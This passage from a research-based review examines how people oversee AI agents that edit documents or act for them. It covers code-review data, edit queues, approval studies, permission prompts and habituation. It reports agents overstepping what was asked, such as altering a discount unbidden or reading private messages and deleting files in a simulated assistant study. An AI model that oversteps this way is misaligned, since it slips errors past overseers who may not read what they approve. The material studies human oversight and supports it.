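*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared the two policies at Apache using its archived emails and code records. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) added five more projects. The Apache data covered almost ten years, with about 4,600 proposed changes and 32,000 committed ones. A change counted as reviewed if at least one other developer replied to it. By that measure, developers reviewed 74% of the proposed changes and 8% of the commits.

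The projects kept no count of defects found in review, so the researchers counted issues instead. An issue was any place where a reviewer inserted a comment into the quoted code. The count includes questions and comments based on a reviewer's misunderstanding, so it is only a rough proxy for defects.

They then modelled the logarithm of the expected number of issues per review, allowing for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the experience of the author and reviewers. At Apache, the coefficient for commit-then-review was −0.30. Since e^−0.30 is about 0.74, later reviews raised about 26% fewer issues than earlier ones. A similar model for the time from the first message to the last gave −0.46, or about 37% less time. Three other projects also used both policies. The researchers expressed every result relative to Apache's review-then-commit; converted into comparisons within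 each project, the figures are roughly these:

| Project | Length of later reviews | Issues raised in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 37% shorter | 26% fewer |
| Subversion | 49% shorter | 35% fewer |
| FreeBSD | 53% shorter | 37% fewer |
| KDE | 78% shorter | 22% fewer |

The changes committed directly at Apache probably had fewer problems to begin with, because only trusted developers could commit directly and they were expected to discuss controversial changes first. The lower number of issues therefore does not mean that reviewers missed a quarter of the defects. The model allows for experience but not for a developer's judgement that a particular change was safe. However, it compares reviews with equal numbers of reviewers, whereas a typical later review had one and a typical earlier review had two. Doubling the number of reviewers went with 46% more issues, so the gap in practice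 was probably wider than 26%.

The times also mean different things under the two policies. Under review-then-commit, the median review took 23 to 46 hours, depending on the project, and the change usually waited that long. Under commit-then-review, the change took effect at once, so the important figure is how long a bad change stayed in the code before someone objected. The median time to the first reply was 1.9 to 4 hours, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up after more than a week. But these figures cover only the problems people noticed.

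The other 92% of Apache's commits drew no reply. Developers on these projects reply only when they have something to add, so Rigby and colleagues took a reply as a sign of a possible problem and silence as fairly normal. One Apache developer had feared that the policy would turn into "commit-then-whatever". But the number of post-commit reviews each month rose and fell with the number of commits (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that reviewers kept up, though it does not prove that anyone read a particular commit. Silence was also a problem when review came before the commit. At FreeBSD, 66% of proposed changes received no response, and many of those were never committed.

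Later review worked under conditions that an office can only partly copy. The changes were small, with medians between 12 and 35 lines, and the projects required each one to be complete and independent of the others. The version control system, which stores the code, automatically emailed the exact lines changed in every commit to a mailing list, so authors could not leave anything out. Experienced developers read the list. At Apache, a reviewer among the most active 5% took part in about 13 of the 18 later reviews in a typical month.

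An office program can produce the same kind of list, and the price change is small enough to review quickly. But the manager may be the list's only reader, and the agent hasn't built up a record on her files, as an Apache developer must do on a project before getting permission to commit. Apache Flink, a related project, asks even experienced programmers to settle problems before committing and to veto changes afterwards only rarely, as a last resort.

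Committing a change also did not release it to users. The Apache Software Foundation's *Decision Making* allows code changes by lazy consensus but requires a majority vote, with at least three in favour, for a release. The rules were stricter for older versions of the server, which people were already running. According to Apereo's *Voting Considerations*, which appears to copy the server project's policy, changes to those versions need agreement before anyone commits them. The manager's unsent proposal is like the code between releases, where a mistake can sit for a few hours without reaching anyone. Once a client is relying on the file, a mistake could affect the client before the manager catches it.

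## How much reviewing each design demands

How much work propose-and-accept adds depends on how carefully the manager would have checked the edits anyway.

Reviewing one edit can take six steps. For the agent's mistaken change to the discount, the manager has to find the edit, read the old and new wording, and recall what she asked for and what the sentence is there to do. She may need to check a fact, perhaps by opening last year's contract to see what discount the company offered. Then she decides whether the edit is right and accepts, rejects, undoes or retypes it.

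| Step | Propose-and-accept | Apply-then-report |
|---|---|---|
| Find the edit | The program marks it | She relies on the change report or compares versions |
| Read old and new | Both are in front of her | She sees the old wording only if the report lists it |
| Recall the context | Up to her | Up to her, and harder if she reads the report days later |
| Check facts or figures | Optional | Optional |
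| Decide | Optional, since she can click without deciding | Optional, since doing nothing keeps the edit |
| Act | Required for every edit | Required only for edits she wants to change |

Propose-and-accept can enforce only the last step. The program can wait for her to click, but it cannot detect whether she opened last year's contract first.

To be sure of catching the discount, she would have to read all five edits under either design. Applying the edits first would save her four clicks, because she would correct one edit instead of accepting four and rejecting one. Batch acceptance, which approves a whole set of edits with one action, would save about as many. So apply-then-report saves her effort mainly by letting her skip some of the reading.

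Someone else may have to do that reading later. If the wrong discount reaches the client, the company's bookkeeper may be the first to notice, when a payment arrives £520 short. The bookkeeper then has to go through all six steps without knowing what the manager told the agent. Unreviewed pending edits also create work, because a colleague who opens the marked-up proposal has to judge the edits or ask the manager about them.

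Neither design helps her find an edit that the agent missed. If the proposal spells out "three per cent" on the last page and the agent searched only for the figure, she has to read the whole proposal to find the omission.

### Most reviewing ends in approval

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, most clearly shows how much reviewing goes into edits that were fine. Users earn reputation points for useful contributions, and those with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest edits to other people's posts. Each suggestion waits in a queue, where it normally takes two approvals to apply it or two rejections to discard it.

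*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,888,805 of these suggestions, made between 2011 and May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84.33% and rejected 15.67%. At two approvals each, the accepted edits took about 6.6 million votes. Reviewers sometimes improved an edit before accepting it, but for most accepted edits, the post would have ended up the same if the site had applied the edit at once.

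Many of the rejected edits would have done little harm either. The researchers classified a random sample of 690 by the reason for rejection. Just over half made changes too slight to be worth having, such as adding blank lines or rewording a clear sentence. About a fifth were really questions, comments or other messages that did not belong in an edit. Only 25.5% were harmful, for example because they broke working code, made a false correction or added spam.

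Harmful edits therefore made up about 4% of the queue. Half of those were spam, vandalism, self-promotion and the like, which an office agent has little reason to produce. That leaves about 2%, so reviewers had to check roughly 50 edits to stop one that damaged the content the way the agent damaged the discount.

An agent could make errors more or less often than the people who suggested these edits. The labels also record what reviewers decided, and reviewers sometimes reject good edits and accept bad ones. Still, if an agent is right most of the time, reviewers under propose-and-accept will spend most of their effort confirming correct edits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rare bad edit would have done.

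### Sending only the doubtful edits to a person

Shanto and colleagues also tested whether software could pick out the edits most in need of review. They described each edit by 35 features, including its length, the popularity of the post and the record of the person who suggested it. They trained a model on 100,000 edits from 2011 to 2022 to estimate the chance that reviewers would reject an edit, then tested it on 20,236 edits from the first five months of 2023. A threshold determines how many edits go to people first. If it is set at 40%, reviewers see every edit with at least that estimated chance of rejection.

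The last column of this table assumes that reviewers rejected 15.67% of the test edits, as they did in the dataset as a whole.

| Threshold | Edits sent to reviewers | Share of rejected edits among them | Rejected edits missed per 1,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 52.3% | 80.8% | 30 |
| 0.60 | 30.3% | 63.2% | 58 |
| 0.80 | 14.6% | 41.7% | 91 |

Picking 14.6% of the edits at random would catch, on average, 14.6% of the bad ones, so the model did almost three times as well as chance. But it missed more than half of the edits that reviewers later rejected. At the 0.40 threshold it missed only about a fifth, though reviewers still had to read half the queue.

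An office program would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The strongest single signal was the contributor's past acceptance rate, which averaged 72% for accepted edits and 50% for rejected ones. In the manager's files, one agent makes all the edits, so its overall acceptance rate can't distinguish good edits from bad. A program could instead track the rate for each kind of edit. If she has accepted the agent's last 40 spelling corrections but rejected a third of its changes to figures, the program should show her the changes to figures first.

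The researchers also tested three language models on a separate sample of 500 edits, half of them rejected, giving them the text before and after each edit and the editor's comment. The language models identified between 24% and 31% of the rejected edits, compared with 78% for the feature-based model at its 0.40 threshold. All three, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026, and newer ones might well do better. A language model in office software can also compare an edit with the user's instruction, an advantage these models lacked.

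The model also predicted whether an edit would be rejected, which is different from whether it was harmful. More than half of the rejected edits were merely pointless, so a model could score well by spotting trivial reformatting while missing a wrong figure. The share of harmful edits caught matters much more to the manager, but the study does not report it.

Shanto and colleagues suggest that a site could automatically accept low-risk edits if no reviewer steps in during a waiting period. Those edits would be at level 6 on the automation scale, while risky ones would stay pending until someone approved them.

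### Suggestions that go stale

Stack Overflow rejected another 147,453 suggestions without any reviewer judging them, because someone else had saved an edit to the same post first and the suggestions no longer fitted the text. Shanto and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis because they reflect timing rather than quality. The excluded suggestions made up about a fifth of all rejections and 3.7% of all suggestions. Including them raises the rejection rate from 15.7% to 18.8%.

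This cost is peculiar to pending edits, because an edit that takes effect at once cannot go stale while it waits.

A stale suggestion wastes the time a volunteer spent writing it, but an agent can redraft the edit in seconds. Redoing the review is harder. Suppose the manager has checked the new fee against the client's contract, but a colleague rewrites the paragraph before she accepts the edit. The agent drafts it again, and she has to read the second version as carefully as the first, since it may contain a new mistake.

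Designers can at least make it clear when a suggestion has gone stale. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that archives a suggestion when a change to the underlying code makes it irrelevant, and labels it with the reason. Shanto and colleagues recommend warning people early that someone else is editing the same post, or offering to reapply a waiting suggestion to the new version. Prompt reviewing helps most, though, because a suggestion is much less likely to go stale in ten minutes than in ten days.

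### Edits the user asked for and edits she didn't

People may also find a suggestion easier to review if they have just asked for it. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, gave 30 people in 14 groups, mostly university staff and students, a shared editor with AI agents for a week. The agents put suggestions in comments and never changed the text themselves. A writer could add the new wording to the document, replace the old wording with it or copy it.

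Participants could select a passage and ask an agent about it in a comment, or they could run a task on the whole document and let the agent choose which passages to comment on. Agents running tasks produced 376 of the 468 comments, and participants wrote the other 92. Participants accepted 136 suggestions in threads that a person had started, but only 16 from comments that an agent had started, which is roughly 4% of the agents' comments. The acceptance logs are missing for one group.

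The researchers suggest that someone who asks about a paragraph is already thinking about it and doesn't have to recall its context. Comments from a task on the whole document can appear anywhere, and there may be dozens of them. Writers who felt overwhelmed ignored some of the comments. One complained that the task left comments all over the document and said they would not want to use such tasks too often.

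Poor suggestions may also be part of the reason. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and nearly every group found its output too long. The writers also chose which passages to ask about, presumably the ones where they wanted help. The study did not compare requested and unrequested suggestions for the same passage, so it cannot separate these causes.

The price change falls between the two kinds of request. The manager asked for the new rate, but the agent chose which passages to edit. She will have the price rise in mind when she reaches the first edit, but she probably won't be thinking about the terms for early payment when she reaches the discount.

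Seven of the 30 participants did not feel in control of the document, even though a person had to approve anything the agents suggested before it entered the text.

### Extra readers for the same edit

At Meta, pending AI edits burdened people who did not need to read them. Developers there review each other's code before it becomes part of the company's products. Maddila and colleagues describe a tool that drafts a patch, a small piece of replacement code, when a reviewer asks for a change in a comment. The code's author can then accept the patch instead of writing the fix by hand.

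In a randomized trial from 17 October to 21 November 2024, some reviews showed these patches to both the author and the reviewer, and others left them out. With the patches, reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the code, and each change spent 5.5% longer in review. Total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant.

Engineers said the design made them feel they had to vet the AI patches before approving the change. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if the reviewer looked at them without approving or rejecting any. Only about a fifth of the patches shown ended up in the code, so reviewers spent much of this extra time on code that nobody used.

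The team then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and left them visible to authors. In a second trial, from late November into December, time in review was 0.4% longer than without patches and viewing time was 1.2% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Authors accepted patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a change, about the same as the earlier 10.7%.

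Collapsing the patches left the job of checking them to the author, who was responsible for fixing the code anyway. Maddila and colleagues did not report how long authors spent checking patches, so the second trial shows that reviewers were no longer noticeably slower, but not that the company saved time overall.

An office program could make the same mistake with tracked changes. If the manager's proposal has 30 pending edits and four colleagues open it to comment on the wording, each of them may feel obliged to judge the agent's work. The program could show the marks to the person who gave the instruction and collapse them for everyone else into a notice that some edits are pending.

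### When edits arrive faster than people can review them

Meta's first trial added a few per cent to each review. Larger problems arise when AI multiplies the number of edits. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before the team merges it, so it works much like a pending edit.

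The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. When the company reached its goal in the tenth month, its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
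|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed reviewing, with the extra work going to quick approvals or AI tools. Someone may still read a change carefully before approving it without comment, so these figures don't measure how closely people looked.

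The company kept prior review, but a third of its changes no longer had any human reviewer. For those, its process had moved towards applying changes first, though nobody may have deliberately chosen that design. A company that wants a person to approve every change therefore has to decide how many changes its people can review. Otherwise, as the queue grows, some changes will probably go unreviewed.

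Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month and allowed for size. The time includes waiting, so the reviewers may not have worked 20% longer. The developers may also have used AI for harder tasks in ways that the comparison did not account for.

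The thinner reviewing caused no obvious damage, which could be an argument for applying edits first. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The study also covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets.

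### From code to office documents

Code reviewers get help that reviewers of office documents rarely have. Meta's tool showed a patch only if it had passed automatic checks, such as whether the program still ran correctly, or if the reviewer had approved it. Those checks do part of the fact-checking. No automatic test catches a wrong discount in a proposal, so the manager has to do more of the fact-checking herself. Workbook formulas are close to code, but few offices test them or ask a second person to review them.

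But the manager knows what she asked for, whereas a code reviewer usually has to work out what a colleague was trying to do. Most office edits are also shorter. The typical pull request in the study by He and colleagues was 61 lines long by April 2026, while the price change alters five figures. We therefore can't infer much about Word or Excel from the exact slowdowns of 5.5% or 20%. The imbalance behind them should carry over, though, since an agent can multiply edits as easily in an office as in a code base, while reviewers have no more time to check them.

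None of these studies timed a person reviewing a single AI edit to a paragraph or formula, and such measurements seem to be rare, if any have been published. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends that researchers who measure the time AI saves also report checking time where they can record it. Its experiment used a language model as the reviewer and specified the burden of checking in the instructions, so it doesn't show how long a person would take.

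The closest studies of prose measure more than reviewing. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that 13 authors spent 46 hours and 33 minutes in an AI writing assistant producing a climate report, which went through 104 versions. That time includes writing and curating as well as checking the AI's text, and may include some idle minutes.

*Editing with AI* (2025) studied doctors correcting AI-written answers to patients' questions. Their effort went into scanning long drafts for problems, and one described the answers as "a maze of information". Nothing marked the faults, so the doctors had to find them themselves, as the manager would if she opened an edited proposal without a list of changes. A participant who tested the writing tool in *TreeWriter* (2026) said that its highlighted changes made versions quicker and easier to compare.

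The effort of reviewing depends on the number of separate edits as well as the amount of text. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) compared ways for AI to add new information to existing articles and counted how many separate changes a reviewer would have to approve. The method that altered the least text needed more than twice as many approvals as the one that grouped its changes into the fewest blocks. An agent can therefore save the manager clicks by grouping its edits, but she can then no longer approve or reject each one separately.

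## Whether people read what they approve

How well propose-and-accept protects a user depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong edits that a reviewer rejects or corrects. A manager who rubber-stamps edits, approving them all without judging them, has a catch rate of zero. She would have ended up with the same files, with fewer clicks, if the agent had applied its edits directly.

Software companies can easily count how often users approve, but the approval rate is a poor guide to the catch rate. Let q be the share of edits that are wrong, s the share of sound edits that people approve, and f the share of wrong edits that they approve. Then:

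approval rate = (1 − q) × s + q × f

The catch rate, 1 − f, is hard to estimate from a company's approval logs. Suppose 2% of an agent's edits are wrong and people approve every sound one. A reviewer who catches every mistake approves 98% of the edits, while one who reads nothing approves 100%. To measure the catch rate, a researcher has to know which edits are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant wrong edits.

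### Why approval becomes automatic

Habit and trust can each lead someone to approve an edit without reading it. Habituation means that people pay less attention to something that keeps recurring and rarely matters, which was Jef Raskin's complaint about confirmation boxes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, often because the machine seems more capable. Habituation makes a careful reviewer less careful over time, whereas someone with automation bias may approve a mistake in the first edit.

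For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues asked 19 people to write a short opinion piece with an assistant that suggested text at the cursor, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. One writer read the suggestions in full until the fourth sentence, then began to trust them and pressed Tab without reading to the end. The same writer thought the sentences sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic, but the assistant ran on an old GPT-3 model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

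Most of these writers accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted anything that did not contradict their own argument. The agent's change to the discount would easily meet that standard, because an offer of 4% for early payment contradicts nothing in the manager's proposal. Three of the 19 writers did not come to trust the assistant; they found it intrusive and resisted it.

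The interface can make careless approval even easier. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec point out in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) that commercial assistants usually return a long list of revisions with a single prompt to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some of the revisions means judging and acting on each one. The difference is small for the manager's five edits but large for a hundred.

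Mistakes also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviewed similar evidence about pilots and concluded that people are fairly poor monitors who often miss critical events. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a better agent's mistakes, though the total they miss could still fall. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 edits and the reviewer catches 60%, 40 remain. If a better agent makes ten and the reviewer catches only 15%, eight or nine remain.

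*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An office program that gave its agent more freedom after a run of approvals could be doing so only because the manager was busy.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

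Tao and colleagues tested whether the way people approve suggestions affects which ones they accept. Students in a data science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. A language model, GPT-4.1, then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal.

Four of the suggestions were sound, and the researchers designed the other four to be flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed putting the central hypothesis after a long background passage. Tao checked a random sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 matched the design.

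The researchers then randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and the second did the same but also wrote a brief reason for every decision. The third could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much as they could in a commercial assistant. The main comparison is between the first two groups, which had 129 students in all. Everyone saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

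In the batch group, students who chose "some" were meant to pick the suggestions they wanted, but a configuration error stopped them from selecting more than one. Their initial choice was still valid, so Tao and colleagues used the batch group only to count how many students accepted everything.

| | Chose only | Chose and gave reasons | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 65 | 64 | 62 |
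| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% | not usable |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% | not usable |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% | 32.3% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds | not reported |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds | not reported |

Students who only chose whether to accept suggestions rejected 35% of the flawed ones and 19% of the sound ones, so they were somewhat more likely to reject bad advice than good. On average, they accepted about 5.8 suggestions, of which about 2.6 were flawed.

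Nearly a third of the students accepted every suggestion, whether they could accept all eight at once or had to decide on each separately. With little more than 60 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but it does not support the idea that separate accept buttons make people judge each edit. That weakens one of the main arguments for tracked changes.

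Having to give a reason did help. Tao and colleagues estimated the effect with a model of the odds of acceptance, meaning the chance that a student accepts a suggestion divided by the chance that the student rejects it:

log odds = 1.93 + 0.40 J − 1.06 F − 1.71 (J × F) + student + suggestion

J is 1 if the student had to give reasons, and F is 1 if the suggestion was flawed. The last two terms account for some students accepting more suggestions than others and some suggestions being accepted more often. For a sound suggestion, having to give reasons adds 0.40 to the log-odds of acceptance, a small increase that could easily be due to chance. For a flawed one, it adds 0.40 − 1.71 = −1.31. Since e^−1.31 is about 0.27, having to give reasons cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%. Acceptance fell for each of the four kinds of flaw.

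The reasons students gave were often shallow. Those who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote a few words of vague praise, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some approved of a general principle, such as that extra evidence is always good, without considering whether this evidence suited their proposal. Others repeated the benefits described in the suggestion. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words, "Not really necessary".

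Even correct rejections could rest on poor reasoning. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, so they might have accepted an invented theory that supported their hypothesis. Similarly, a manager who rejects the discount because she dislikes giving discounts would let through a change that mistakenly raised the fee.

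It is unclear why writing reasons worked. Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons spent about 37 seconds on each suggestion, compared with 15 seconds for those who chose without giving reasons, so the benefit may have come from the extra time. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues think suspicion cannot be the whole explanation, because suspicious students would also have rejected more of the sound suggestions.

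They also warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates of ordinary use. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would produce, and nobody graded the work. If rare mistakes are harder to notice, the catch rate in an office could be lower than 35%. On the other hand, the manager might check more carefully than the students, who had little to lose, because a wrong discount would lose the manager money.

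Writing a reason for each of 200 edits would also take the manager about two hours, at 37 seconds each, and by the end she might well be typing "fine" every time.

### Approvals in coding tools

Programmers have approved agents' work in larger numbers than any other group, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which wanted to ask them less often. In manual mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before running a command on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) defended the decision to replace most of those requests with an automated check.

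Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and the arithmetic above suggests that a careful reader would also approve nearly all of those, so the 97% alone does not show that people have stopped reading. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude Code presented for approval.

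Developers may reject plans more often than permission prompts because they read plans more closely. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, while the developer is still thinking about what she wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and may be one of dozens that day. But she may reject a plan only because she wants something added, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Nobody planted faulty plans to test whether developers read them more closely.

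Many users also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used the setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The equivalent in a spreadsheet or word processor would be a user who tires of pending edits and switches permanently to direct editing, even for the contracts she most needs to check.

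*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents' work on users' files and found that some users avoided review in the same way. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those, users had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. Tracked changes avoid this problem for text, but a panel that shows a spreadsheet formula without its result has the same problem.

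Anthropic also measured directly how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts.

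This decline is consistent with habituation. However, testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who had seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. Habituation also cannot account for most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Automation bias is a likely explanation, and so is indifference, because the testers were working in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

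The company had an interest in the result because it was arguing for fewer prompts. A shell command, a terse technical instruction to a computer, can be hard even for a professional to read, while the manager can read "a 4% discount" without training. The testers' 13.6% is therefore probably a poor estimate for office edits, but the decline over a session is more likely to carry over because it depends less on what the prompts contain.

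Longer-term evidence comes from open-source projects, where people review code that agents submit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these submissions. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When the researchers grouped the pooled reviews by reviewer experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while comments on the code fell by 22%.

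The obvious objection is that the agents may have got better, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality, so they looked for other signs:

| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Were later submissions smaller and easier? | The typical size stayed about the same |
| Did reviewers become more lenient towards everyone? | Approval of people's code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June |
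| Did experience or the calendar date predict approval better? | Experience |

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the agents improved. If agents' code got better while people's did not, approval would rise only for agents' code, as the second check found. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the whole pattern best, especially because the same reviewers who began approving more also wrote fewer comments. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the work was waiting in a queue.

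### An agent with an inbox and a calendar

Programmers may not be typical users, and a coding project differs from an inbox. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions across a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

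One group had to allow or deny every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. The table shows the share of prompts each group approved for some of the unrequested actions.

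| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Set rules, then asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The people who decided on every action caught about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did, and approved the other 96 of 238. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since many users would be happy for an assistant to confirm a flight, but even excluding that action, the group approved about a third. They spent an average of about eight seconds per action.

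The participants' prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved. Yan had also just asked them which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take, which probably made them more cautious. No real account was involved, so nothing was at stake.

Cutting the number of prompts did not make people stricter. Those who had set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but still approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fatigue cannot explain this. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already taken precautions. The groups are not strictly comparable, though, because people who had set rules saw prompts only where their own rules called for them, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment ended.

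Participants in every group said they felt highly in control. Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said the same, reasoning that they could always change the text later. A designer who asks users whether they feel in control will therefore learn very little about how many mistakes those users catch.

Put side by side, the catch rates run from 14% to about 60%:

| Who approved | What they approved | Share that was wrong | Catch rate |
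|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Commands in a coding tool | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Tao's students, choosing only | Revisions to their own proposal | Half | 35% |
| Tao's students, giving reasons | Revisions to their own proposal | Half | 59% |
| Yan's participants, asked every time | An assistant's actions | 7 in 18 | 60% |

The lowest rate comes from the study with the rarest errors, as research on rare targets predicts. But the studies also differ in their tasks, their participants and how easy the mistakes were to recognise, so the table does not show how much rarity matters. None of the studies tested people on office edits where, say, one in 50 was wrong.

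### When the agent does more than the user asked

Pilots faced this problem long before office workers did. They generally prefer management by consent, where the automation acts only after they approve, mostly because it leaves them in control. They lean towards management by exception, where it acts unless they object, when they are busy, short of time or dealing with something unimportant. Their general preference for consent leaves open whether they understand what they approve.

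In Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, thirty pilots each flew eight descent scenarios and responded to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every scenario contained a conflict, in which either the clearance made incompatible demands or the aircraft's automation proposed to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation implemented the clearance wrongly, and were most likely to miss the error when the automation did more than they expected.

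The agent's change to the discount is an error of this kind. The manager will probably find the figure she asked for in the right place and be satisfied. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several software practitioners also described agents that did more than expected while staying inside the permitted workspace. A permission system that only controls which files an agent may access would not stop the change to the discount, because the manager gave the agent the proposal to edit.

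Olson's 2001 review explains why pilots miss this kind of error. In highly automated cockpits, they check only the instruments that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all of them. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, for example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the approach because these may no longer apply. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it. A list of changes at least saves the manager from guessing where the agent made edits, provided she reads all of it.

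Looking in the right place may not be enough either. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. A change list for a price review would be full of similar percentages. Grouping the edits by meaning, with price rises under one heading and discounts under another, would make an unusual edit easier to see.

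In Olson's study, pilots with low trust in automated systems tended to be poor at detecting conflicts, as did pilots with high trust in air traffic control. The first result complicates the usual advice to trust automation less. Olson attributes the missed conflicts to weak feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Someone who distrusts an agent without knowing its usual mistakes may be no better at finding them, which could also be why a general note that AI makes mistakes helped Tao's students so little.

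### Whether anyone reads the change report

With apply-then-report, there is no approval click that can become automatic, but the user has to choose to look. The share of mistakes she catches is roughly r × c, where r is the chance that she opens the report or checks the file, and c is the chance that she notices the mistake if she does. The experiments on approval measure r and c together, because they count testers as failing whether they clicked without reading or read the command but missed the danger. For change reports, there is some evidence about how often users notice mistakes when they look (c), but apparently none about how often they look (r).

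In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants checked an agent's finished work in Google Sheets. One task required putting the non-fiction books on a separate sheet, but the prompt omitted that instruction and the agent didn't do it. Only 67% of participants correctly judged whether the task was complete when they had just the chat, but all of them did when they had a view that showed the agent's steps as a workflow. A report that shows what the agent did can therefore expose even an omission. But participants were told to check, so the result applies only to people who have already decided to look.

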